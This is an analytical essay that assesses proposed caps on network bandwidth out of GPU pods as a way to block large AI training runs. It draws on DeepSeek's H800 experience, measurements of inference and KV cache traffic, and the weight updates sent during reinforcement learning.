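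Meta chose the faster links partly because of a projection of how much they would improve performance at different cluster sizes. A projection is weaker evidence than a comparison of two real clusters. Meta also wanted to allow for growth, since it expected the cluster to become part of a one-gigawatt site. Still, the decision shows that Meta valued the extra bandwidth even though average gradient traffic would use only a percent or two of the links. It was planning for bursts and for mixture-of-experts models, whose expert traffic is much heavier.

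Ardestani and colleagues also measured some effects of those bursts. In large training runs, GPUs sometimes stop computing while they wait for data. Because the whole cluster does this at once, the data centre's power use swings sharply enough to put the electricity grid at risk. Meta runs meaningless calculations in the gaps to reduce these swings. The gaps show that real runs don't overlap communication and computing perfectly, so for conventional training the true slowdown under a cap should lie between the two versions of the formula.

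In this kind of training, every replica waits for the slowest one, so a slow link on one pod would delay all the others, just as one GPU that is short of power does.

Meta's cluster also has a second fast route out of each pod, a frontend network that gives each GPU 200 Gb/s, or 1.8 TB/s for a group of 72. That is about eight times as much as in a typical cluster, so removing only the backend, as Plan A suggests, would leave even more bandwidth for gradients in Meta's cluster.

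Meta's choice between 50 and 100 GB/s per GPU has little bearing on a cap on pods, because both options give a group of 72 GPUs several terabytes per second, which is thousands to millions of times more than the caps under discussion.

### The 600 GB/s line and the H800

The United States has already tried to use link speed to keep China from training advanced AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security said at the time that its October 2022 export rule was meant to stop China from using advanced chips and supercomputers for military planning, weapons design and surveillance. According to the law firm Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the rule's 600 GB/s threshold applied to the combined speed of all a chip's inputs and outputs, excluding links to ordinary memory.

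Nvidia's H800 was a version of the H100 whose NVLink connections ran at 400 GB/s instead of 900, counting both directions. Nvidia also slowed the high-precision arithmetic that scientific simulations often use. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

Each H800 could send its neighbours in the same node 200 GB/s, of which DeepSeek achieved about 160. Zhao and colleagues say that the company compensated by fitting each eight-GPU node with eight InfiniBand network cards, one per GPU. InfiniBand is a fast network for joining servers, and each card could send 50 GB/s, or about 40 in practice. DeepSeek's engineers then designed the training run, and part of the model, around these two speeds:

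- They gave up tensor parallelism in training, because it depends most on NVLink, although they could still use it when serving the model.
- They overlapped communication with computing. Their scheduling method, DualPipe, works on a forward pass and a backward pass together, so that a GPU can compute on one while it exchanges data for the other.
- They restricted which experts a token could use. V3 has 256 experts to choose from in each of its expert layers, and each token goes to eight of them. DeepSeek put the experts on eight nodes, 32 to a node, and limited each token to four nodes. A token crosses InfiniBand once per node, and NVLink then passes it on to the right GPUs, so it makes at most four slow trips instead of eight.

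With these changes, up to 20 of the processing blocks on each GPU moved data instead of calculating. DeepSeek didn't repeat the run on H100s, so the exact slowdown from the slower links is unknown. But its engineers report that they ran nearly all the communication during computation, so it caused little delay. The full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour, excluding earlier research and test runs. By DeepSeek's own benchmarks, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of the time.

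The number of chips seems to have constrained DeepSeek more than the chips' speed did. Zhao and colleagues say the network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000.

### Why Commerce dropped the line

The Bureau of Industry and Security removed the 600 GB/s threshold in October 2023, long before DeepSeek published these results. To explain the removal, it cited public comments, recent technological developments and its analysis of how the old rule had affected national security. In the text of the new rule, the bureau attributes its finding about "nearly comparable" chips to press reports, public comments and intelligence agencies.

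The new criteria contain no interconnect transfer rate. In the same document, the Bureau told a commenter who had asked how to calculate the rate that it "retains this parameter", but this looks like a mistake.

The replacement criteria depended on a chip's processing performance, a score that combines its arithmetic speed with the length of the numbers it works on. A data-centre chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a high enough score per unit of chip area. A second tier covered somewhat weaker chips. The Bureau added the density test to stop buyers from getting round the limit with a larger number of small chips that would be just as powerful together. That worry makes sense only if buyers can join many chips together effectively, which the interconnect criterion was supposed to prevent. According to Export Compliance Daily, officials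 said the density test would catch the H800 and the A800, another Nvidia chip designed to comply with the 2022 rule. The change blocked new sales but did not affect H800s already in China.

The H800 episode is good evidence against limits on a chip's rated link speed. The rule slowed NVLink by a bit more than half, and DeepSeek moved its heaviest traffic to another kind of link. Gradient synchronization between replicas runs mostly over the scale-out network, so a limit that mainly slows NVLink has little effect on it. Such a limit also affects inference, because serving a large model needs fast links inside the pod. The episode suggests that training isn't uniquely dependent on the fastest links between neighbouring chips, at least when good engineers are free to redesign the model.

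DeepSeek's example is much weaker evidence about a cap on a whole pod. DeepSeek worked around a slow link by using a different, fast one, but a working uplink cap would leave no other route. In DeepSeek's cluster, 128 GPUs could together send 6.4 TB/s to the outside, about 50 million times the 125 KB/s cap that Scher and Thiergart propose. Under that cap, a pod would take 124 days to send V3's gradients once. Overlapping the exchange with computing wouldn't help, because the pod would run out of useful things to compute long before the exchange finished.

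Pod caps do have a different weakness when a run is as small as V3's. Its 2,048 GPUs would make only sixteen pods of 128. If DeepSeek had fit the training into one pod at the same efficiency, that pod would have finished in about two and a half years without sending any gradients outside it. Even a cap of zero would then have slowed the run only sixteenfold, far less than the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart want.

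## How much communication serving models takes

A cap is only useful if the pods under it can still serve users. Some serving traffic has to cross a pod's boundary because users and their prompts are outside it. The partial results that chips pass to one another cross it only if the operator spreads a request over several pods. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that user traffic passes through every level of a data centre's network, while much of the traffic between machines can stay on the lower levels.

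The case for a cap depends on user traffic being small and traffic between pods being avoidable. It is easy to show that text traffic is small. Traffic between pods is harder to avoid, because companies have been sending more and more data between machines to make serving cheaper.

### Prompts in, responses out

The 1.4 MB/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate for a 72-GPU rack serving DeepSeek-R1 assumes that each GPU handles 10,000 tokens per second, about the most that current hardware achieves, and that a token takes up two bytes:

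72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 1.44 MB/s

Scher and Thiergart did a similar calculation for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and got a much lower figure. Meta had reported that 16 GPUs could process about 5,000 prompt tokens per second or generate about 1,000 response tokens. At that rate, a pod of 128 GPUs would process 40,000 or generate 8,000. Llama has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one, and the pod needs 85 KB/s for prompts or 17 KB/s for responses. As a check, they also calculated how much text a pod took in during Llama's training, when it processed 131,072 tokens every 6.2 seconds. That came to 45 KB/s, about half the figure for prompts.

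The newer estimate of tokens per second per GPU is 32 times the older one. Most of that difference is probably real, since R1 needs about a tenth as much arithmetic per token as Llama and GPUs have become faster.

A higher estimate comes from *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief by Lucid Computing, a company developing its own version of a cap. Lucid models a 72-GPU rack that serves a model with 6 trillion weights and reads up to 450,000 tokens per second. At four bytes per token, the size of plain text, that comes to 1.8 MB/s. Lucid triples this to 5.4 MB/s to account for encryption and the formatting that web software adds to every message. An AI research tool produced these figures, and nobody has checked them on a real rack.

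Lucid Computing recommends a cap of 125 MB/s, to leave room for images and other bulky data. That is a thousand times the cap Scher and Thiergart suggest, and nearly ten times the 13.1 MB/s they think low-communication training of Llama would need. Lucid's design can allow such a high cap only because it also limits how much memory a pod has.

### The two-node experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin then measured some traffic, in a project supervised by Aaron Scher, a co-author of the proposal they were testing. They used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 GPUs, joined by one 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. The servers had no NVLink, so the two GPUs in each exchanged data at about 32 GB/s, roughly a twentieth of the speed in a machine with NVLink.

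For the forbidden work, they trained Llama 3.1 8B and a small mixture-of-experts model, Mixtral 3.7B, across both servers. Both runs continued the training of existing models; the Llama run lasted 400 steps. For the permitted work, they used three models:

- Llama 2 70B answered text queries with responses of up to 1,024 tokens each.
- Stable Diffusion XL drew images of 1024 by 1024 pixels from short captions.
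- Wan2.2, a video generator, made five-second clips at 480 by 832 pixels.

Training sent an average of 1 to 3 GB/s between the servers. Text serving sent about 10 KB/s, roughly 100,000 times less than the lower training figure. Image generation peaked near 700 KB/s. Video generation sent less than image generation, because the GPUs computed for a long time between clips. All three permitted workloads stayed below the proposed limit of 1 MB/s once the models had loaded.

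The factor of 100,000 is less informative than it looks because the training software split every weight matrix among all four GPUs. The GPUs therefore had to collect weights from each other in each forward pass as well as exchange gradients. A developer trying to save bandwidth would put a whole copy of such a small model on each server.

The text server, though, was nearly idle. In the run that compared the three kinds of output, it received one request every two seconds and answered each with about 500 words, or very roughly 170 tokens per second for each GPU. That is a sixtieth of the rate in the paper's estimate for a rack. If the 10 KB/s came from a similar load, the server sent and received about 30 bytes for every token it wrote. Most of this was probably prompts, message formatting and background traffic, and a busy server would spread some of it over more tokens. But an inspector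 who bases a cap on the two-bytes-per-token figure could easily set it too low.

The text model also ran on a single server, whose 160 GB of GPU memory could hold the model's 140 GB of weights at two bytes each. The measurement therefore couldn't include any traffic from splitting a model over several machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that production systems often use dozens of GPUs on many nodes, and that they ignored common techniques such as KV caching. They also left out the experiments that AI researchers run all day, which take up a significant share of chip time, and they ran no scientific software.

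### Experts on many chips

When a mixture-of-experts model serves users, its chips exchange about as much data per token as they do in the forward pass of training. For DeepSeek-V3, this was up to 5 MB, while the token's text takes two bytes. According to *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025), the worst-case volume is proportional to the number of experts each token uses, the number of layers and the length of the list of numbers that represents a token.

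At 10,000 tokens per second, a GPU would have to send up to 50 GB/s of this traffic, which would fill an ordinary 400 Gb/s link. Any uplink cap that restricts training would be too low for this traffic, so the chips that share a set of experts have to be in the same pod.

Delay matters as well as volume. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) measured one exchange, with 128 tokens on each accelerator, at about 152 microseconds on a slower network and 18 on a fast one. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) points out that V3 has 58 expert layers that need two exchanges each, which makes 116 for each new token. Together these would take about 18 milliseconds on the slower network and 2 on the fast one. A user who expects 50 tokens per second needs one every 20 milliseconds, so the exchanges on the slower network would take up nearly all the available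 time.

*Co-Fabric* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from a whole system running DeepSeek-R1 on 64 accelerators in eight servers, with a 400 Gb/s Ethernet link for each accelerator. The system took 230 seconds to read a batch of 512 prompts, about 3 MB of text, and the accelerators spent about 80 of those seconds exchanging data. Writing the responses took 249 seconds, including 89 seconds of data exchange. The team's own faster network cut the communication time in both stages by about three-quarters, and it raised throughput by 30 to 80 percent across their tests. The team works for a company that builds servers, so it had a reason to pick a weak baseline, but 400 Gb/s per accelerator is a normal speed for a scale-out network.

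It is less clear how large the group of chips needs to be. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) compared spreading a model's experts over 8 GPUs and over 64 in the same rack. With 128 tokens on each GPU, the larger group finished an expert layer in 103 microseconds instead of 182. With one token per GPU, or with very large batches, spreading the experts more widely doesn't reduce each GPU's work. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* found that one group of 256 GPUs had higher total throughput than eight groups of 32, even with slower links, because it stored the experts once and had more memory left for users' requests.

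Software can make up for some of this. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe a program called TileRT that generated text with GLM-5, a 744-billion-weight model, on a single server of Nvidia B200 GPUs. It delivered up to 500 tokens per second to each user, about three times as many as a 72-GPU rack running ordinary software. However, the server only generated responses, so another machine presumably processed the prompts and sent it the results.

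### Moving the KV cache

In serving, the largest data flows between machines occur when one machine reads the prompt and another writes the response. Reading the prompt (prefill) takes a lot of arithmetic, while the speed of writing the response one token at a time (decode) depends mostly on how fast a chip can get data from its memory. Large operators now often use separate machines for the two phases, so that each can have suitable hardware and long prompts don't delay other users' responses. The machine that reads the prompt builds up a KV cache, a store of intermediate results for each token, which must be copied to the machine that writes the response.

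*HBF Sucks?* (2026) gives the size of the cache for an ordinary model:

bytes = 2 × tokens × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The heads are parallel parts of a layer, and each stores its own key and value for every token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with eight KV heads each, and each key or value is 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, the cache takes 131 KB per token. This is consistent with the estimate in *CALVO* (2026) of over 1 TB for ten million tokens of that model's cache. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with the same number and size of KV heads, so it needs about 516 KB per token. If Scher and Thiergart's pod read 40,000 tokens per second and sent the cache to another pod, it would send about 21 GB/s, or 240,000 times as much data as the text it took in.

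Newer models need much less communication. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper from Tsinghua University and Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, measures how fast an eight-GPU server produces KV cache while it reads prompts. With MiniMax-M2.5, a conventional model, the rate reached 60 Gb/s for 32,000-token prompts. Models with hybrid attention, in which most layers keep a small summary of fixed size instead of a record of every token, produced between 0.8 and 8 Gb/s. Moonshot's own hybrid model, which has a trillion weights, produced 3.2 Gb/s for a 32,000-token prompt. The resulting cache is still about 11,000 times the size of the prompt.

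Operators can also cut the traffic by choosing more carefully what to store. *To Keep or Not to Keep* (2026) tested a system that predicts which parts of the cache a server will need again. On a small cluster, it reduced transfers from 394 to 184 GiB per hour, and throughput rose by a fifth because the system kept more of the useful parts. The remaining traffic was still about 55 MB/s, while the text produced would fit into 10 KB/s.

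### Agents that reload their past

An AI agent, such as a coding assistant, calls the model again each time it runs a command or reads a file. Each call contains the whole session so far plus a little new text. The operator can avoid reprocessing the earlier text by saving the KV cache and reloading it at every turn.

*DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied sessions recorded while DeepSeek was training agents. Sessions in the longest set averaged 157 turns. A typical turn had 32,700 tokens of history and only 429 new ones, so 98.7 percent of the prompt was already in the cache. GPUs running DeepSeek-V3.2 had to load about 22 GB of cache for every 10^15 operations they performed. An H100 can do roughly that many operations in a second, so eight at full speed would need more than three times the 50 GB/s that a server's storage link provides.

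The GPUs spent much of their time waiting. The storage links of the servers that processed prompts were full, while those of the servers that generated responses were mostly unused. When Wu and colleagues sent some of the cache through the idle links, the same hardware finished batches of agent sessions up to 1.87 times as fast.

The table shows how large these flows would be if all of them crossed the boundary of a 128-GPU pod. It assumes sixteen servers, each working at the measured rate.

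| Traffic | Rate per pod | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Text responses, Llama 3.1 405B | 17 KB/s | Scher and Thiergart |
| Text prompts, Llama 3.1 405B | 85 KB/s | Scher and Thiergart |
| Text, DeepSeek-R1 at 10,000 tokens/s per GPU | 2.6 MB/s | Sarbakysh and Moskvin |
| Low-communication training of Llama, for comparison | 13.1 MB/s | Scher and Thiergart |
| KV cache, Moonshot's hybrid model | 6.4 GB/s | *Prefill-as-a-Service* |
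| KV cache, MiniMax-M2.5 | 120 GB/s | *Prefill-as-a-Service* |
| Conventional training of Llama, for comparison | 131 GB/s | Scher and Thiergart |
| KV cache reloaded for agents, storage links full | 800 GB/s | Wu and colleagues |

A serving system that moves its KV cache between pods can therefore use as much bandwidth as ordinary training, or more. Separate limits on incoming and outgoing traffic wouldn't solve the problem. Agents mostly load data, but a pod also has to save the cache for the tokens it adds, about 600 per turn compared with 32,700 loaded. Saving even that 2 percent would take about 15 GB/s, roughly a thousand times what low-communication training needs.

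### Can the cache stay inside the pod?

The usual reply is that none of this traffic has to cross a pod's boundary. An operator can put the machines that process prompts and those that generate responses in the same pod, keep the saved caches there too, and send each user's next request back to the pod that handled the last one. Lucid Computing argues that a single rack can serve its 6-trillion-weight model this way. The weights take up 6 TB of the rack's 13.5 TB of GPU memory, and most of the rest is free for the KV cache.

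Some good evidence supports this reply. Wu and colleagues ran their system on 48 GPUs and then on 1,152, with 24 times as many agents, and each batch took almost the same time. The large system had no throughput advantage over a collection of small ones, although Wu and colleagues expect it to cope better with sudden bursts of requests. However, both sizes used a shared storage system, which a capped pod would have to replace with its own.

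*Prefill-as-a-Service* also gives a rough estimate of how much throughput operators would lose if they couldn't send the cache between clusters. It models a system in which 32 fast GPUs read the long prompts and send the cache to a separate cluster of 64 slower ones. The link carries only about 13 Gb/s on average, yet the system handles 54 percent more requests than 96 of the slower GPUs working as one cluster. Most of that gain comes from the better chips, and at equal cost the advantage is about 15 percent. These figures come from a model fitted to measurements of individual servers. If they are about right, an operator who had to give up such transfers would lose around an eighth of the throughput. That is more than the 5 percent slowdown that a clean threshold allows, but it wouldn't stop anyone from serving users.

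Storage for agents might be a bigger problem. Wu and colleagues estimate that the caches in active use on their 48-GPU system took up between 69 and 681 GB, which a rack could easily hold. But their simulated agents never paused, while real agents wait for programs to finish and for people to answer, which lets a server handle more sessions. By their reasoning, if pauses make each session last five times as long, the caches take up 25 times as much space, or about 17 TB at the top of the range. A current rack has about 30 TB of fast memory, so this would be a tight fit for a busy service. Disks inside the pod would provide more room, though a regulator may want to limit those too.

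Operators could instead discard the cache and have the model reread the whole session at each turn. This would hardly affect the bandwidth, since 33,000 tokens are only about 66 KB of text, but in the recorded sessions the model would have to read about 77 times as many tokens. Lucid Computing's design would nearly force operators to do this. To prevent pods from cooperating on a training run, it sends each request to a randomly chosen pod out of at least a hundred, so an agent's next turn would almost never reach the pod that holds its cache. Lucid notes that the resent text fits under the cap, because a pod's reading speed limits how much text it can take in, but its bandwidth calculation leaves out the extra computing.

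Lucid acknowledges other drawbacks of its design. A pod is allowed only to answer requests, so web searches, code execution and other tools have to run elsewhere. Lucid predicts modest changes for ordinary text services, but much more disruption for researchers who debug programs interactively or read directly from data stores.

Nobody has published a test of a large commercial service under a cap of a few megabytes per second per pod, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin name the traffic of production systems as one of the main unknowns. Some engineers want serving to use more communication. *An Internet for the KV Cache* (2026) proposes managing caches across the whole internet, much as web companies store copies of popular videos near their viewers. The longer the industry builds software that assumes caches can move freely over networks, the more of it the industry would have to rewrite to comply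 with a cap.

### Loading the model

The weights have to cross the boundary at least once. In the two-node experiment, loading the model briefly exceeded the 1 MB/s limit during the first inference run. At 1 MB/s, Llama 2 70B would take 39 hours to load, and a 6 TB model would take more than two months. Even under Lucid Computing's much looser cap, the 6 TB model would need about 13 hours. Operators who switch pods between models as demand changes during the day couldn't wait that long.

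Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest three ways round this. Inspectors could judge traffic by its total over a long period, allow rare bursts, or have the operator first load the weights onto a server that the inspectors trust. That server would confirm that the model is on an approved list and then send it to the pod at full speed. The trusted server seems best, because a rule that merely permits bursts also lets a pod collect the latest weights from a hidden training run. But the trusted server would be much less convenient for developers who change the weights every few minutes, as in reinforcement learning.

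### Images and video

Images and video are harder to accommodate than KV caches because they have to reach the user, so no change to the serving software can keep them in the pod. In the two-node experiment, the image generator made one picture every two seconds, so peaks of 700 KB/s suggest about 1.4 MB per picture, which is typical of a format that preserves every pixel exactly. At the same pace, 128 GPUs would send out about 45 MB/s, more than three times what low-communication training of Llama needs. Formats that discard invisible detail, as most photographs on the web do, might cut this to a fifth, but that would still be far above any cap designed for text.

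Lucid Computing estimates that incoming images take 50 to 150 bytes per token, compared with four for text, and that a rack mostly processing such images needs 30 to 60 MB/s in total. Video would probably need less per frame, since successive frames are similar, but a model can process a recording much faster than real time.

Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing models to take in any medium but to produce only text. That would work for an agent that looks at screenshots and replies with typed commands, and the cap on outgoing data could stay as low as it is for text. But the incoming link would then be fast enough to deliver new weights, so inspectors would need another way to check what arrives.

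The same trick can't help a service that generates video. Scher and Thiergart say that an agreement might have to block generated images and other bulky output, and that this restriction may be acceptable given what is at stake. The low traffic that Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured for video is only mildly reassuring, because it reflects how slowly their GPUs made each clip. Faster chips and better generators would increase the traffic. An ordinary high-definition stream takes about 5 Mb/s, so a 128-GPU pod that could produce 21 of them in real time would send out as many bytes as one taking part in the low-communication version of Llama's training run, and an inspector who only counted bytes could not tell the two apart.

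## Reinforcement learning, where training looks like inference

Reinforcement learning can be mistaken for inference, the opposite of the confusion with video, because thousands of chips can help train a new model while their network traffic looks like that of a text service.

Pre-training teaches a model to predict existing text. Reinforcement learning then improves the resulting base model using text that the model itself generates. Most of the computing goes into generating this text, using the same operation as answering a customer.

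### One turn of the loop

Developers repeat four steps, hundreds or thousands of times:

1. Inference servers load the current weights and generate rollouts. The model usually attempts each task, such as a bug to fix, several times.
2. A program scores each rollout, for example by running the software's tests or checking the final answer.
3. A smaller group of chips, the trainer, runs a forward and a backward pass over the scored text and changes the weights.
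4. The trainer sends the new weights to the inference servers, which start on the next batch.

Many developers use a method called GRPO for the third step. It compares each rollout with the other attempts at the same task:

change in weights ∝ average of (score − group's average score) × (gradient of the rollout's log-probability)

A rollout's gradient points in the direction that would make the model more likely to write that rollout again. Suppose two of eight attempts to fix a bug pass the tests and score 1, while the rest score 0. The group average is 0.25, so the formula multiplies the gradients of the two successes by 0.75 and those of the six failures by −0.25. The model becomes more likely to write text like the successes and less likely to write text like the failures.

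Rollouts don't depend on one another, so the servers that generate them don't need to average anything with each other. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Nvidia and Aalto University that delivers new weights to rollout servers. In one test, each step used eight rollouts for each of 64 tasks. If every rollout ran to 50,000 tokens, the batch would be about 50 MB of text.

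Training an agent also resembles serving one. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, trained a coding agent with about a trillion weights. Cursor ran the practice environments on ordinary processors, separate from the GPUs, and used almost the same software as in its product. The GPUs therefore received tool results and sent back commands, as they do when a customer uses the agent.

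Some developers do send extra data with the text. In a mixture-of-experts model, small numerical differences can make the trainer choose different experts from the ones used to generate the rollout, which adds noise to the update. Cursor's inference servers therefore return a list of the experts used for each token in every layer. For a model built like DeepSeek-V3, with eight choices in each of 58 layers, that list would take about 464 bytes per token before compression, over 200 times as much as the text. A pod writing 8,000 tokens per second would send out 3.7 MB/s of this data, thirty times the cap that Scher and Thiergart propose. But the list is an optional refinement, and models without experts don't need it.

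A rule that assumes training communicates and inference does not would classify rollout generation as inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin limit the assumption to "large-scale pretraining", which makes it much easier to defend.

### How much of the computing is rollouts

Laboratories seldom publish how they divide their computing. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports one of the few comparisons, xAI's statement that it used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. That shows fast growth, but without Grok 3's figure it doesn't show what share of Grok 4's computing went to reinforcement learning.

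The share also depends on whether one counts arithmetic or chip time. Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pre-training. For reinforcement learning they use lower ranges, 5 to 20 percent in one place and 1 to 10 percent in another, because generating text uses chips less efficiently. The same number of operations takes about twice as much chip time in reinforcement learning, and perhaps much more.

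The final runs that produce released models took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, 12 percent of the Chinese company Z.ai's and 23 percent of its competitor MiniMax's. Much of the rest went to experiments and to generating synthetic data, which is also inference. An interconnect cap that stops only the final pre-training run therefore leaves most of a developer's research computing alone, though many of the experiments may also depend on fast links.

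The split within reinforcement learning is better documented. Jiang and colleagues put rollouts at over 70 percent of agent training time. For Kimi K2, Moonshot's trillion-weight model, they cite 12,202 seconds of rollouts per step, or 87 percent of the step, which implies that a whole step lasted about 3.9 hours. A faster rollout system called Seer cut the rollouts to 8,267 seconds.

Suppose a developer spends as many operations on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, but chips run half as efficiently during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then takes two-thirds of the chip time. If rollouts take up 70 to 87 percent of that, generating text uses about half of the run's chip time. The rollout percentages are shares of elapsed time, so this estimate also assumes that rollout and training chips are equally busy.

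### Sending the new weights back

The weight update is the one large transfer left. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the weights sent back from the trainer usually take far more bandwidth than the samples sent to it. At two bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model is about 2 TB. Jiang and colleagues estimate that moving a slightly larger model between two Amazon data-centre regions takes 87.5 minutes at the speed they measured. At 1 MB/s the transfer would take more than three weeks, so a cap that low would stop anyone from sending the full weights at every step.

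Developers no longer have to send the weights in full. The trainer keeps a four-byte copy of each weight, but the inference servers use a version rounded to two bytes. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain why the rounded version barely changes. In the two-byte format, a weight has to move by roughly 1/256 of its size to change its rounded value. Reinforcement learning uses small steps, typically around 0.000003, because larger ones make training unstable. A weight of 0.1 needs to move by about 0.0004, which could take over a hundred steps in the same direction.

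Nearly every weight in the precise copy changes at each step, but only about 1 percent of the rounded values do. The trainer can therefore send just the positions and new values of that 1 percent, and the servers end up with exactly the same weights as if it had sent them all. Hu and colleagues checked bit for bit that the weights matched during a 500-step run on a 30-billion-weight model, where the rewards were almost identical with and without this method. They also found that fewer values change in coarser number formats, with only 0.07 percent changing at one byte per weight.

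For each system, the last two columns of the table show how long one update would take to reach a pod under the caps suggested by Scher and Thiergart and by Sarbakysh and Moskvin.

| Model | Full weights | Sent per update | At 125 KB/s | At 1 MB/s | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2, 32 billion weights | 62 GB | 62 GB | 5.7 days | 17 hours | Miahi and Belilovsky |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 14 GB | 108 MB | 14 minutes | 2 minutes | Miahi and Belilovsky |
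| Nemotron-3 Super, 120 billion | 247 GB | 5.8 GB | 13 hours | 1.6 hours | Jiang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 31 GB | 2.9 days | 8.6 hours | Hu and colleagues |
| Composer 2, 1.04 trillion | about 2 TB | about 5 GB | 11 hours | 1.4 hours | Cursor |

The DeepSeek figure is a projection, and compression would roughly halve it. The Nemotron figure comes from a stress test in which 3 percent of the values changed, more than in real training. Cursor says only that its updates come to "a handful of gigabytes", listed in the table as five. That is several times less than the other measurements suggest for a model of that size. Cursor used a four-bit format for part of the training calculation, and the coarser rounding may explain the difference.

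Cursor sends an update at every training step. If its steps lasted 3.9 hours, like Kimi K2's, a pod would have to receive 5 GB per step, or about 360 KB/s. That rate is under the 1 MB/s cap but about three times the stricter one. Lucid Computing's cap of 125 MB/s would let a pod receive the entire 2 TB, uncompressed, in 4.6 hours.

Updates can also be less frequent. Miahi and Belilovsky compared weights up to eight steps apart, the largest gap that earlier research recommends for servers using out-of-date weights. In models of up to 7 billion weights, fewer than 2 percent of the rounded values had changed, against about 1 percent after a single step. Updating once every eight steps would therefore need about a quarter of the average bandwidth of updating after every step.

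The sparse updates also weaken the case for separate limits on incoming and outgoing data. A pod that generates rollouts takes in weights and sends out text, just as a serving pod does after loading a new model, so a strict limit on outgoing data doesn't hinder it. Only the trainer has to send weights out. At 17 KB/s, enough for Llama's text responses, a 5 GB update would take 3.4 days to send. This would slow training about 21-fold relative to Kimi K2's pace, but only if inspectors knew which pod was the trainer and capped it.

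### Runs with scattered rollout workers

Prime Intellect, a company that works on decentralized training, has already trained a model this way on computers in many places, connected over the public internet. It built INTELLECT-2 in 2025 from a 32-billion-weight model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes three kinds of worker. Rollout workers, which made up most of the computing power and could use consumer-grade graphics cards, generated the attempts. Validators checked that the attempts were genuine, and trainers updated the weights. A tree of relay servers passed the new weights to the rollout workers, which kept generating text with the old version until the new one arrived.

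INTELLECT-2 sent all 62 GB each time, which took 14 minutes on average, at about 74 MB/s. A cap of 1 MB/s would have disrupted the run badly. Miahi and Belilovsky later ran a similar system, called grail, on models with 7 billion weights. Its rollout workers were also scattered around the world, but it sent sparse updates averaging 108 MB. The models' scores on mathematics and programming problems rose steadily. At the same ratio, INTELLECT-2's updates would have been about 0.5 GB and taken about eight minutes to send at 1 MB/s.

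Composer 2 is a much larger example. Cursor generated its rollouts in clusters in the United States and Europe, and the whole job used GPUs in three regions. The trainer uploaded each update to ordinary cloud storage, and each cluster downloaded its own copy, so the clusters needed no direct connection to the trainer.

### The trainer and LoRA

A cap can still slow a trainer that occupies more than one pod, because its replicas have to average their gradients. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 percent of gradient values are non-zero, so they are not sparse. But reinforcement learning steps are much longer than pre-training steps, so this exchange needs less bandwidth. A trillion-weight model has about 2 TB of gradients, so a pre-training step of 10 seconds needs 200 GB/s per pod. A reinforcement learning step of 3.9 hours with one exchange needs only about 140 MB/s.

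A cap of 1 MB/s would still slow that exchange about 140-fold. The developer could do better by fitting the trainer into one pod. Suppose a run normally uses 100 pods, and rollouts take 87 percent of the chip time. The other 13 percent is 13 pods' worth of work, so a single training pod would need 13 times as long, and the remaining pods would have more than enough time for the rollouts. Moving pre-training from 100 pods to one would make it take 100 times as long. For a developer with eight pods, a cap would hardly slow reinforcement learning, because the training work would take only about one pod.

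LoRA (low-rank adaptation) makes the gradients themselves smaller. The developer freezes the base model and trains only a small set of added weights, the adapter. For a weight matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns, the adapter consists of two thin matrices, *m* by *r* and *r* by *n*, whose product is added to the original. It has *r*(*m* + *n*) weights instead of *m* × *n*. For a 7,000 by 2,000 matrix with 14 million weights, an adapter with *r* = 16 has 144,000, or about 1 percent as many.

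An adapter of that proportion for a trillion-weight model would have 10 billion weights and take up 20 GB. Almost every value in an adapter changes at every step, so Hu and colleagues send adapters whole. LoRA might therefore save no more than sparse updates of the full model do when the developer updates rollout servers, unless the developer chooses a smaller *r* or adapts fewer matrices. Its advantage is in the exchange of gradients between training pods, where sending 20 GB once every 3.9 hours takes 1.4 MB/s. A cap of 1 MB/s would slow that exchange by less than half.

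With ordinary fine-tuning steps of 10 seconds, the same adapter would need 2 GB/s, which a cap would still block. But many such jobs fit inside one pod and never use the uplink.

Miahi and Belilovsky also reduced the trainers' traffic without LoRA. Four trainers each ran up to eight steps alone, as in DiLoCo, and then exchanged only the changes large enough to alter the rounded weights. For a 7-billion-weight model, each trainer sent 1.77 GB per exchange instead of 30.5 GB, and the model learned mathematics about as well as with the full exchange. At the same ratio, a trillion-weight model with Kimi K2's long steps would need roughly 2 MB/s. This is a long extrapolation, since they did not test the method on anything larger than the 7-billion-weight model.

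### Is it enough to block pre-training?

A defender of interconnect limits can accept all of this and still argue that rollouts don't matter much, because reinforcement learning needs a capable base model. An agreement that prevents larger base models might eventually stop progress from reinforcement learning too.

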